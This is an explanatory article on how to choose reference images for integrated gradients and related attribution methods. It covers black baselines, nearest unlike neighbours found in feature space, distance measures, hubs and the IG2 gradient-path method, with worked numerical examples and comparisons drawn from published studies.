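# Choosing counterfactual reference images for feature attribution

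## What a reference image does in an attribution

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, such as each pixel of an image, a number for how much it contributed to that output. Many of these methods compare the input with a second image, called the reference image. The usual reference is plain black. Some researchers instead use an image from another class that the model represents in much the same way as the input. For example, to explain why a model labels a photograph "Doberman", they might compare the photograph with one of a Rottweiler.

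### Scores, representations and contrasts

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. GoogLeNet, the network that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) studied in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, takes 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in total, and returns scores for 1,000 classes. The raw scores, called logits, can be any real number. A function called softmax usually converts them into positive numbers that add up to one.

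The model computes class scores from an image through many layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers (activations) from the one before. The activations that an image produces at a given layer are its representation at that layer. As Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) point out in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, all classes share most of this processing. The earlier layers detect all the features that matter for any class, and only the final linear layer weighs them to give each class a score. Two images with the same representation just before that layer therefore get the same scores. So if the model puts the reference image in a different class from the original, their representations there must differ, though they can be close.

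Another class is useful in an explanation because people who ask "Why is this a Doberman?" usually have an alternative in mind. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of work in philosophy and the social sciences, says one of that literature's most important findings is that explanations answer "why P rather than Q?", even when nobody mentions Q. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. If Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot, the heat explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would account for either. Lipton added that a sensible question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Similarly, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) notes that people are more likely to ask "why crow rather than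 magpie?" than "why crow rather than emu?".

The same holds for pictures. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, imagine a classifier for apples, oranges and bananas. Roundness helps explain why the classifier chose "apple", but not why it chose "apple" over "orange", which colour should explain. A contrastive explanation of this kind differs from a counterfactual one, which looks for a minimal change to the input that would lead to another outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) criticizes researchers for often conflating the two. A reference image of another class has elements of both, since its class supplies the foil and its pixels supply an altered input.

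### Integrated gradients

For a linear model, the obvious attribution for a feature is its coefficient times its value. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, so the nearest equivalent is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one pixel changes slightly. But when a network is confident, small changes barely affect its score, and the largest gradients can be at irrelevant pixels. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* gives the example of a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the high-gradient pixels were to the left of the camera or above it, and blacking out parts of those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.9966.

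Their remedy, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) set out in full in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is integrated gradients (IG). It needs a baseline, the point from which the comparison starts. The baseline may be the reference image itself or something built from it. For a score $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

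As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient with respect to pixel $i$ along that line. The factor in front multiplies that average by the change in the pixel's value from baseline to input.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable function to show why the averaging matters. The score equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient at the input is zero, so a method that relies on it gives $x$ no credit, although the score has risen from 0 to 1. Along the path from baseline to input, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the score.

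In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum, taking the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and averaging. In the toy case, five points give 0.8 and twenty-five give 0.96. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 per cent. There is a way to check, because integrated gradients has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

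The attributions add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the path between them. If the computed sum misses that difference by much, the calculation used too few points along the path. Completeness holds for every baseline, so an attribution can pass this check even if its baseline is poorly chosen.

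How much hangs on the baseline is easiest to see with a linear score. Let $F = 2x_1 + x_2$. The gradients are 2 and 1 everywhere, so the integral drops out and each attribution is simply the weight times (input minus reference). For the input (3, 4), which scores 10:

| Reference | Score at reference | Attribution of feature 1 | Attribution of feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
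| (3, 1) | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 4) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The model and the input are the same in every row, but feature 1 gets the larger share, nothing, or everything, depending on the reference. All of these attributions are correct, because each compares the input with a different reference.

The contrast depends on the user's choice of $F$ as well as the reference. Suppose a network gives the input a logit of 8 for Doberman and 3 for Rottweiler, and gives the reference 2 and 9. If $F$ is the Doberman logit, the attributions add up to 6 and explain why the input gets a higher Doberman logit than the reference. If $F$ is the Doberman logit minus the Rottweiler logit, they add up to 12 and explain why the network favors Doberman for the input but Rottweiler for the reference. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes a difference of this kind to concepts rather than pixels. For tissue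 slides, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses as $F$ the squared distance between the logits at each point on the path and the logits at the reference.

Shih and colleagues think it would not work to keep the black image and put the contrast entirely into $F$. They expect the Rottweiler score to stay close to zero all the way from the black image to the Doberman, so subtracting it changes almost nothing.

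### The trouble with a black image

To say that something caused an outcome, one imagines the case without it, and Sundararajan and colleagues took a black image to be the case without any objects. They also found that the network's score for a black image was close to zero, so the attributions nearly add up to the input's score and the user can ignore the baseline. They wanted the baseline to have no content of its own as well, because a near-zero score doesn't guarantee that. One can make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, but if that altered picture is the baseline, the attributions may reflect it as much as the input.

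*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines the baseline as an uninformative input such as a black image. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, compare it to the stationary road against which people measure a car's speed. On this view, explanations should start from zero because pixel values do.

With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the input is black, so those pixels get no credit whatever the network does with them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal stay dark in the attribution map. The article also describes a medical model with blood sugar among its inputs. A patient with a reading of zero would be dying of it, but an all-zero baseline would give that reading zero importance.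 Choosing a baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, met the problem in pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where low values are the sign of disease, so the black baseline matched the feature it was supposed to lack.

A black image is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network's behaviour near it is unpredictable. Cui and Fan report that an object detector still returns boxes and class scores for a black image, and they accept those outputs as the zero point. This is awkward for anyone who wants the baseline to represent "nothing". Using a real photograph as the reference makes only that end of the path natural. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that the blends between any two images are mostly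 unnatural too.

How much harm a black baseline does depends on the images. Geiger and colleagues measured how much of the attribution fell outside the annotated region of disease. On the pressure recordings, it was 85 per cent with a black baseline and 72 per cent with their best generated counterfactual, a synthetic healthy version of the input. On brain scans the gap was much smaller, 65 per cent with black and 60 per cent with the counterfactual, and black did better than blur, noise or white.

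### What a better reference has to satisfy

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG2*, ask three things of a counterfactual baseline:

- Validity: the model assigns it to the other class.
- Closeness to the data: it looks like something that could have come from the training set.
- Relevance to the input: it resembles the input enough for a direct comparison of features.

Shih and colleagues had proposed nearly the same list four years earlier. Geiger and colleagues have a version for medicine, which they call semantic missingness. In place of validity, it requires only that the evidence for the disease disappear, not that the model favour any particular alternative.

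It is hard to find a reference image that is valid, realistic and close to the input, though meeting two of these criteria is easy. Zhuo and Ge judge that a black image meets none of them. A random photograph from the other class is valid and realistic but unrelated to the input. A slight, calculated distortion of the input can change the model's classification while staying very close to the original, but the result is usually unrealistic.

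Relevance is the least obvious of the demands, and it repeats Lipton's point about similar histories. To illustrate it, Zhuo and Ge shifted a handwritten 1 to different positions in the frame and explained it by comparison with 7s. A 1 differs from a 7 in the area at the top left of the 1, wherever the 1 is in the frame, but integrated gradients with the 7s as baselines mostly picked up differences in position.

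With a relevant reference, the factor that made black a poor choice starts to help. Pixels on which the two images agree get no credit, which is right if the images agree on whatever the two classes share. In the ideal case of Geiger and colleagues, the reference differs from the input only at the pixels responsible for the prediction, so every other pixel gets exactly zero. They also prove an upper bound on the error that is proportional to the reference's distance from that ideal, but this does not guarantee that the nearer of two references gives the better map. The microscope argument still applies, because a photograph of a Rottweiler has content of its own, which will show up in the attribution. Someone who asked "why not a Rottweiler?" wants that content there, but someone who asked only "why a Doberman?" may not.

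### Two meanings of "near"

Researchers who want a reference close to the input in the model's representation space may be doing one of two different things. We write $h(x)$ for the model's representation of $x$.

One way to get a reference image is to select it from a collection of real images. The researcher discards the images of the input's own class and picks, from the rest, the image $r$ with the smallest distance between $h(r)$ and $h(x)$. This image is the input's nearest unlike neighbour. It is an unaltered photograph, and how near it is to the input depends on which images the collection contains.

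In the other approach, movement, the researcher starts with a reference $r$ and alters the input $x$ by $\delta$ until $h(x + \delta)$ is close to $h(r)$. Zhuo and Ge's method, IG2, does this and uses the altered input, a synthetic image, as its baseline. The reference doesn't have to be near the input beforehand, and by default Zhuo and Ge draw theirs at random from other classes.

Both differ from nearness in pixels, which is what Shih et al. and Geiger et al. mean when they ask for a baseline close to the input. Two photographs of dogs in the same pose may be far apart in pixels but close together in a late layer of the network.

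### Scores for comparing attributions

Researchers compare references mainly by two kinds of measure. One is mask overlap, which is how well an attribution map agrees with an outline of the relevant region, usually drawn by a person. Arras and colleagues, for instance, calculate the share of the total attribution that falls inside the outline. This measures agreement with people, so if a network recognises cows by the grass around them, even a perfectly accurate map would score badly.

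*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores, which use the model itself to evaluate an attribution. The deletion score measures how fast the model's confidence falls as pixels are removed from the image in order of attribution, highest first, so a small area under the confidence curve is good. The insertion score measures how fast confidence rises as pixels are added in the same order to a blurred or blank image, so a large area is good. Both scores need a fill for the missing pixels, and *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that even for a linear model, which attribution method scores best depends on that fill.

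## Finding the nearest image of another class in feature space

Choosing a stored image as the reference is simpler than altering the input. Researchers often call the search for the nearest unlike neighbour a search in feature space because it compares representations rather than pixels.

### The search

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the pool, meaning the set of images to search. This is usually the model's training set or a part of it.
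2. Run the model on every image in the pool and keep those that it assigns to the counter-class.
3. Choose a layer, and record the representations there of the input and of each remaining image.
4. Measure the distance from the input's representation to each of the others.
5. Take the image with the smallest distance, or the $k$ images with the smallest distances if the attribution method can use several.

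Write $P$ for the pool, $f$ for the model's predicted class, $c'$ for the counter-class and $d$ for the distance. With $h$ for the representation, as before, the chosen reference is

$$r^* = \arg\min_{r \in P,\; f(r) = c'} d\big(h(x), h(r)\big)$$

The search takes little computation because a program can compute the pool's representations once and store them. For 50,000 images, each represented by 2,048 numbers, a search takes about 100 million subtractions, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second.

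Searching a smaller pool of images usually gives a more distant neighbour. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to turn images of one class into images of another, using pairs of neighbouring images from the two classes. It finds each training image's neighbour in a new random batch of images from the other class, so the same image can get a different partner each time it is used.

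Step 2 uses the model's prediction to determine an image's class, as Zhuo and Ge's validity criterion requires. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, also use a reference that the model assigns to the counter-class, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) defines the nearest unlike neighbour as the closest training point with a different prediction. Other researchers use the dataset label instead. For example, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, take the nearest training example whose label differs from the model's prediction for the input.

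The choice matters most when some labels are wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 photographs labelled "Rottweiler" really show Dobermans. Those 10 are probably closer to an input that shows a Doberman than any photograph of a Rottweiler is, so a search by label would pick one of them nearly every time. A 1 per cent error rate in the data would become a far higher one among the references. The attribution would then compare one Doberman with another, and its scores would sum to nearly zero.

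Filtering by prediction removes the mislabelled Dobermans that the model recognises, but keeps Dobermans that it mistakes for Rottweilers. These are fair examples of what the model treats as a Rottweiler, but they would puzzle a human viewer. In *NICE*, a method for tabular data, Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) exclude such cases by accepting a neighbour only if the model puts it in another class and its label matches that prediction. They argue that the model's predictions are better justified around a neighbour that passes both tests, and that a retrained model would be more likely to classify it the same way. But models make many of their mistakes near the boundary between two classes, so this stricter filter tends to remove some of the closest images.

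### From past cases to copied features

The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by looking up similar ones with known solutions. A case-based system can explain a refused loan by showing a similar applicant whom the bank also refused. It can also show the most similar applicant whom the bank accepted, since the differences between the two applicants suggest why the loan was refused. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) count such cases, called nearest unlike neighbours, among the earliest counterfactual explanations in AI. Because these neighbours are real cases, they are always realistic, but they may differ from the input in many ways unrelated to the decision.

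Later methods try to reduce those differences. Keane and Smyth's 2020 method, which Brughmans and colleagues use as a benchmark, lets an explanation change at most two features and sometimes finds no explanation within that limit.

*DisCERN* (Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2021) finds the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest example from another class by straight-line distance. It then copies the neighbour's values into the input, one feature at a time, until the model's prediction changes. An attribution method sets the order in advance, and the features with the largest scores go first. The attribution can explain either the input or the neighbour, and the two orders may differ. In the paper's illustration with five features, one order changes the prediction after two copies and the other after three. If the prediction doesn't change sooner, the copying ends when the input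 is identical to the neighbour.

NICE also copies values from the neighbour, but it re-evaluates the remaining features after each swap. Brughmans and colleagues give an example with six features, three of which are the same in the input and the neighbour. The program tries each of the other three swaps separately and keeps the one with the highest reward. The predicted class has not changed, so the program tries adding each of the two remaining swaps, and the better one changes the class. The reward can be the change in the model's score per feature swapped or per unit of distance, or it can favour combinations that look like the training data. In tests on 40 datasets, the versions with different rewards showed a trade-off between realism and small changes.

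DisCERN starts with an attribution and uses it to reduce the differences between the input and its neighbour to a few. Methods that use reference images reverse this order. The researcher starts with the neighbour, and the attribution method then divides the difference in score between the two images among all the pixels.

DisCERN and NICE compare rows of a table, where each column has a fixed meaning such as income or age, but a pixel has no fixed meaning. If a dog in a photograph moves ten pixels to the left, a large share of the pixel values change although the content does not. This is the main reason to search for images by their representations.

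### Four distances

Let $u$ be the input's representation and $v$ a candidate's. Four common distances between them are

$$d_{\text{Euclidean}} = \sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2} \qquad d_{L1} = \sum_i |u_i - v_i|$$

$$d_{\text{cosine}} = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} \qquad d_{\text{Mahalanobis}} = \sqrt{(u-v)^\top S^{-1}(u-v)}$$

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points in feature space. It squares the difference in each feature, so one difference of 4 counts as much as sixteen differences of 1. It ignores differences in scale, so a feature that ranges over hundreds outweighs one that ranges from 0 to 1. It also ignores correlation, so when two features carry the same information, that information counts twice.

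L1 distance adds up the gaps without squaring them. It has the same two weaknesses, and it also ignores how the difference is spread, so one gap of 4 counts the same as four gaps of 1.

Cosine distance depends on the angle between the two representations but not on their lengths. If every activation for one image is twice that for the other, the distance is zero, even though the class scores may differ a lot.

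Mahalanobis distance corrects for the scale and correlation of features by using the inverse of $S$, the covariance matrix of the representations. It gives more weight to differences in directions where images vary less, but the classifier may hardly use those directions. $S$ is also hard to estimate. For 2,048 features it has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer images than features.

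A small example shows how much the choice can matter. The representation has two features, and the input's is (3, 4). The score for the input's class is $F = -2z_1 + z_2 + 3$, which gives the input a score of 1. A negative score means the other class. There are three candidates:

| Candidate | Cosine | L1 | Euclidean | Score | Attribution of feature 1 | Attribution of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
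| A = (6, 8) | 0 | 7 | 5 | −1 | 6 | −4 |
| B = (3, 1) | 0.178 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| C = (5, 6) | 0.001 | 4 | 2.83 | −1 | 4 | −2 |

These three distances each give a different reference. A is nearest by cosine distance because it points in exactly the same direction as the input, although it is twice as long. B is nearest by L1 distance because it matches the input on feature 1 and is 3 away on feature 2, for a total of 3, while C is 2 away on each feature, for a total of 4. C is nearest by Euclidean distance because its straight-line distance from the input is about 2.8, compared with 3 for B.

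The score is linear, so each attribution is found by subtracting the reference's value from the input's and multiplying the result by the feature's weight. Feature 2 raises the score for the input's class. Reference A has more of it than the input does, so feature 2 counts against the input's classification and gets −4. Reference B has less of it, so feature 2 counts in favour and gets 3. Changing only the distance measure therefore gives a user opposite answers about whether feature 2 supported the model's decision.

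The Mahalanobis distance depends on the rest of the data. If features 1 and 2 are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the distances are 3.28 for A, 1 for B and 2.11 for C, so B becomes nearer than C.

Researchers who work with tabular data have to rescale features, because otherwise differences in income in dollars would outweigh differences in age in years. Brughmans and colleagues divide each difference by the feature's range, so that no feature can add more than 1 to the total distance. The What-If Tool, an earlier program that also looks up nearest unlike neighbours, divides by the standard deviation instead. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) replaces each value with its quantile, meaning its rank among the training values, before taking the L1 distance. These methods all rescale each feature separately, so they don't correct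 for correlations between features.

None of the four formulas includes the classifier's weights. If the example had a third feature with a weight of zero, a candidate that differed from the input only on that feature could look distant, though the model would score the two identically. Euclidean distance does set a limit, however. For a linear score with weights $w$,

$$|F(x) - F(r)| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert u - v \rVert$$

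In the example, $\lVert w \rVert$ is about 2.24, so the input's representation must move at least 1 / 2.24 = 0.45 before the score falls from 1 to 0. No image of the other class can be closer than that. The nearest one in the pool, C, is more than six times that distance away.

### Which layer, and whose features

Which image is nearest also depends on the layer. Early layers respond to edges and colours at particular places in the frame, so the nearest images there tend to share the input's colours and layout. Later layers respond to parts and whole objects. Many networks then average over all positions, which discards most of the information about where things are. After this averaging, the nearest Rottweiler might have the same pose as the Doberman but be on the other side of the picture.

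That is awkward for integrated gradients, because the attribution will reflect the dogs' positions, as it did when Zhuo and Ge compared shifted 1s with 7s. So a late layer is better for finding images with similar content, and an early one for finding images that line up.

Comparing images by their class scores would discard too much information. Two images with different content can have nearly the same scores because the model is unsure about both in the same way. Even the layer before the scores can be uninformative. Late in training, networks often show neural collapse, in which the representations of a class's training images gather around a single point. All the Rottweilers in the training set are then about equally far from a given Doberman, and their order by distance may have little to do with what the images show.

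The features need not come from the model being explained. Sevellec and colleagues measure Euclidean distance between representations from a variational autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress images into short lists of numbers and rebuild the images from those lists. They chose the autoencoder to find pairs with related content. The classifier being explained affects the pairing only through its predicted classes.

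In the explained model's own feature space, two images are close if the model represents them similarly, even if they look very different to a person. If the model ignores backgrounds, the nearest image may have a very different one, but this does limited harm because the background should also receive little attribution. A separate encoder might choose an image whose background matches but which differs in features that the model does use. However, a separate encoder has a clear advantage for comparing two models. If both classify the pool in the same way, they get the same reference, so any difference between their attribution maps comes from the models.

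An experiment by Shih and colleagues shows the risk of choosing baselines without using the classifier being explained. As baselines, they used counter-class versions of handwritten digits, made by a generative network trained separately from the classifier. They then replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. An explanation of a randomized classifier should look random too, but the baselines and attribution maps hardly changed. Both did change when they used the classifier in training the generative network. Retrieval with a separate encoder has the same weakness, except that randomizing the classifier would change which images pass the filter in step 2.

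### When no image is close

The search always returns an image, even if the nearest one is far away. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) looks for pairs of images that differ in only one concept, such as which digit they show. But real images of a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 rarely match in all other respects, such as style and stroke width. The resulting pairs are therefore approximate, and finding them this way assumes that the distance between representations reflects similarity in everything except the chosen concept.

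Shih and colleagues used the counter-class training image with the smallest Euclidean distance in pixels as the reference, an approach they trace to a 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, these nearest neighbours were mostly unrelated to the inputs, and the maps showed scattered attributions. On photographs of house numbers, the maps put more weight on the background. On images of apples and oranges, shapes from the reference sometimes appeared in the map. Searching in feature space should find references closer in content, but only if the pool contains them.

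A researcher can check for this by comparing the distance to the nearest unlike neighbour with the distance to the nearest image of the input's own class. If the unlike neighbour is many times as far away, it probably differs from the input in much more than its class. One response is to give no explanation, as Zhu and colleagues do when the model has seen too little data like the input. When the model has seen enough, they show a nearest unlike neighbour if the classes overlap and a feature attribution if the classes are well separated. Their experiments support part of this rule, because the nearest unlike neighbour tended to be closer when the classes overlapped more around the input.

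Another response is to go only part of the way to the neighbour. Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) do this in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* to explain programs that learn by trial and error, for instance in the strategy game StarCraft II. They report that in many cases no stored example is close enough to the input. So they encode the input and its neighbour with a variational autoencoder and move from the first representation toward the second, stopping as soon as the predicted outcome changes. The decoder turns the stopping point into a synthetic scene that is closer to the input than the neighbour is.

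### Nearly equal distances and hubs

In a representation with many features, the nearest image may be only slightly nearer than the others. Suppose that each of $n$ features is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance between two such representations is a sum of $n$ terms that average 2 each, so it averages $2n$. Its standard deviation is only $\sqrt{8n}$, because high and low terms largely cancel. As $n$ grows, the standard deviation becomes small compared with the average.

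ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features in its last layer before the scores. If those features were independent, a typical distance would be 64, with a standard deviation of about 1. The nearest of 1,000 candidates would be about 61 away, less than 5 per cent closer than the average candidate. Real features are correlated, so the nearest candidate stands out more. If the 2,048 features varied as though there were only 50 independent ones, the standard deviation would be about 10 per cent of the typical distance. Plotting the distances for a few inputs shows how much they vary for a particular network. If they are nearly equal, cropping the input slightly differently could change which image is nearest.

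The same arithmetic produces hubs, which are images that come out nearest to many different inputs. A candidate close to the average of all representations is slightly closer than usual to every input. In the 2,048-feature example, a candidate whose squared length is two standard deviations below the mean would typically be 63 away from an input rather than 64. Distances vary so little that this difference often determines which candidate is nearest.

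A hub can mislead anyone comparing many attributions. If one photograph of a Rottweiler is the reference for hundreds of Dobermans, each map will carry traces of that photograph, and the resemblance between the maps might look like a regularity in the model. Counting how often each image is the nearest will reveal such hubs. Subtracting the average representation and then using cosine distance removes the hub's advantage in this example, because cosine distance ignores length.

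A stricter remedy is to use each image only once. *Do vision models know that three is three?* does this by choosing the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance. Sevellec and colleagues set no such limit, so several images in a batch can share a partner. With one-to-one matching, however, some inputs can't be paired with their nearest image because it is paired with another input.

### Distance to the boundary and distance to the data

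In the example with A, B and C, the input was 0.45 from the point where the prediction changes but 2.83 from the nearest real example of the other class. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied how these two quantities vary between models. They estimate the distance from a representation $z$ to the boundary as

$$d_{\text{bd}}(z) \approx \frac{|g(z)|}{\lVert \nabla g(z) \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

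where $g$ is the gap between the two highest logits and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For a linear score, this is the calculation that gave 0.45. Their second quantity, local support, is the distance from $z$ to the $k$th nearest stored example of the model's second-choice class, usually with $k = 20$. A small value means that there are real examples of that class nearby.

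The researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of each of several pretrained encoders, which they left unchanged. They then moved each representation toward the second-choice class, within a fixed radius and for a limited number of steps, and recorded how often the prediction changed. Local support involves looking up stored examples, but the test itself moves representations and produces no image.

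Encoders with almost the same accuracy gave very different results. On handwritten digits, two encoders whose accuracy differed by 1 percentage point differed by 65 points in how often the prediction changed. The pairs closest in accuracy differed by 53 points on simple shapes and 27 on chest X-rays. Scale may explain some of this. All encoders used the same radius for a given dataset, and the same radius allows a smaller relative change when an encoder produces larger feature values.

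Gemou and colleagues avoided that problem in a second experiment by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the final classifier from different random starting points. The success rate still varied widely, while accuracy stayed about the same. They also varied the strength of a penalty on large weights, which moved the boundary. Fewer predictions changed as the boundary moved farther away.

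Changing the prediction did not always lead to a region with real examples of the new class. Distance to the boundary predicted success much better than accuracy did, and adding local support improved the prediction further. One search was meant to turn the representation of an 8 into that of a 3. The ordinary search failed and ended 11.32 from the nearest real 3. With an added pull toward nearby 3s, the prediction changed and the search ended 6.06 away. The nearest training image to each end point was displayed only to show which region the search had reached.

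These results suggest that a retrieved reference is less sensitive to the final classifier than a movement toward the boundary is. When only the classifier changes, the distances between stored images stay the same, so the nearest unlike neighbour changes only if images enter or leave the counter-class. Images near the boundary are the most likely to do so, and they are also the most likely neighbours, so the reference isn't completely stable. The attribution also depends on the classifier's weights, so it can change even if the reference does not. Changing the encoder alters all the distances.

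### Nearest or most typical

A nearest unlike neighbour tends to be an unusual member of its class, since the class's typical members lie farther from the boundary. Delaney and colleagues found that people prefer more typical counterfactuals when they make their own. They trained a network on handwritten digits, picked 50 images it had misclassified, and asked 42 students to edit each one so that the network would label it correctly. Another five students did the same for 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas. Four computer methods then produced counterfactuals for the same images.

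On the digits, people changed the images more than three of the four methods did. The fourth, which rebuilds the image with a generative network, made changes about as large as people's or larger. Half of the students working on digits were told to make the smallest possible changes. Their edits were smaller than the other students' but still larger than the typical machine edit. The network had classified one doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the methods that produced a result changed a few pixels almost imperceptibly.

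The human versions were also closer to typical members of the class. Delaney and colleagues measured this by comparing gradients rather than activations, treating two images as similar if training on either would change the network's weights in a similar direction. In another test, they used the counterfactuals as the only examples for a simple classifier and measured how well it recognised real images. The human versions scored 50 on digits and 56 on doodles, where 100 is the score for a set of well-chosen typical examples. The best machine versions scored 49 on both.

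The task probably encouraged participants to produce typical examples. Every input was an image the network had misclassified, and the target was its true class, so a participant who saw a badly drawn 5 could make it a clearer 5. Explaining why a correctly classified Doberman is not a Rottweiler would instead require changing it into a different breed. Delaney and colleagues also averaged all the participants' versions of each image before most comparisons, which smooths out individual quirks. Still, their results give reason to doubt that people always find the smallest difference most useful. However, a typical Rottweiler used as a reference may differ from the input in pose, lighting and background, and all of these differences can receive attribution.

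### Nearest or random

No published experiment appears to test the central assumption directly, by comparing the image nearest in representation with random images of the same class as references for attribution. Shih and colleagues came closest, but they chose the nearest images by pixel distance. They pasted objects onto background scenes and treated each combination of object and scene as a class. When two classes share only the scene or only the object, the attribution should fall on the part that differs. Their measure divides the average attribution in the shared part by the average in the part that differs, so lower is better.

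| Baseline | Different object | Different scene | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.711 | 2.440 | 1.591 |
| Nearest counter-class image, in pixels | 0.850 | 1.254 | 0.852 |
| Random counter-class images | 0.610 | 1.074 | 0.846 |
| Generated counterfactual | 0.459 | 1.027 | 0.747 |

The nearest image did worse than random ones in both kinds of comparison. The random images came from a version of expected gradients, which normally averages over many baselines, so averaging may explain part of their advantage. The generated counterfactuals did best. They resemble the input more closely than any stored image does, which suggests that closeness helps when the reference is close enough to the input.

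Albini and colleagues found that using near neighbours helped, though they tested tabular data rather than images. They explained decisions about loans and wine quality with SHAP, an attribution method that compares the input with a set of background examples. The background was either the 100 nearest examples with a different prediction or a sample of all such examples. They then measured how much the features with the highest scores had to change before the decision changed. Explanations based on near neighbours required smaller changes on all three datasets.

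That test favoured the near neighbours in two ways. It measured route length on the same quantile scale used to define nearness. It also used the neighbours to decide in which direction to change each feature, whereas the other explanations relied on a general trend across the whole training set. Better directions, as well as better attributions, may therefore have contributed to the better routes.

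Geiger and colleagues used medical images to compare generated healthy versions of each input with three alternatives drawn from real healthy images: one random image, the average of all of them, and 50 random images used together. The generated versions consistently did better. With one random healthy image as the baseline, 75 per cent of the attribution on brain scans fell outside the diseased region, which was worse than with a plain black image. None of the three alternatives was the healthy scan nearest to the patient's own.

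## Moving the input toward the reference's representation

The nearest stored image of another class may still differ from the input in pose, lighting and background, and a straight path between the two gives those differences some of the attribution. Zhuo and Ge's IG2 creates its baseline by altering the input until its representation is close to the reference's, which avoids comparing the two images pixel by pixel.

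### Building the path

The program looks for a change $\delta$ to the input $x$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert h(x+\delta) - h(r)\rVert_2^2$$

By default, the representation $h$ comes from the layer just before the class scores. The reference stays fixed throughout. The search works as follows:

1. Start with the unaltered input, $z_0 = x$.
2. Compute $g_t$, the gradient of the distance with respect to every pixel of the current image $z_t$. This is the direction in which the distance grows fastest.
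3. Divide $g_t$ by its own length, multiply it by a fixed step size $\eta$, and subtract the result from the image.
4. Repeat for $k$ steps and keep every image along the way.

In symbols, each step is

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert}$$

Zhuo and Ge call the sequence of images GradPath and the last image GradCF, where CF stands for counterfactual. Dividing the gradient by its length leaves only its direction, so every step is equally long. Because the steps don't shrink near the goal, the path may end by jumping back and forth around it.

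The changes can be large. For ImageNet photographs, with pixel values from 0 to 255, Zhuo and Ge use a step size of 1,024 and 500 steps. Spread evenly over the 268,203 numbers in a 299 × 299 colour image, one step would change each number by about 2, and 500 steps in the same direction would change each by nearly 1,000, about four times the range from black to white. In practice the steps change direction and some pixels change much more than others, but nothing in the algorithm keeps GradCF close to the input.

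### Multiplying two gradients

IG2 then adds up the gradients of the score $F$ for the input's class along GradPath. The attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \frac{\partial F(z_t)}{\partial z_i}\cdot \frac{\eta\, g_{t,i}}{\lVert g_t\rVert}$$

The left-hand factor is the score's sensitivity to the pixel. The right-hand factor is the distance the pixel moves in that step, with the sign reversed because attributions run from baseline to input. A pixel gets a large attribution only if the score is sensitive to it and changing it brings the representation closer to the reference's. In ordinary integrated gradients, the right-hand factor is the pixel's difference from the baseline divided by the number of steps, so it is the same at every step.

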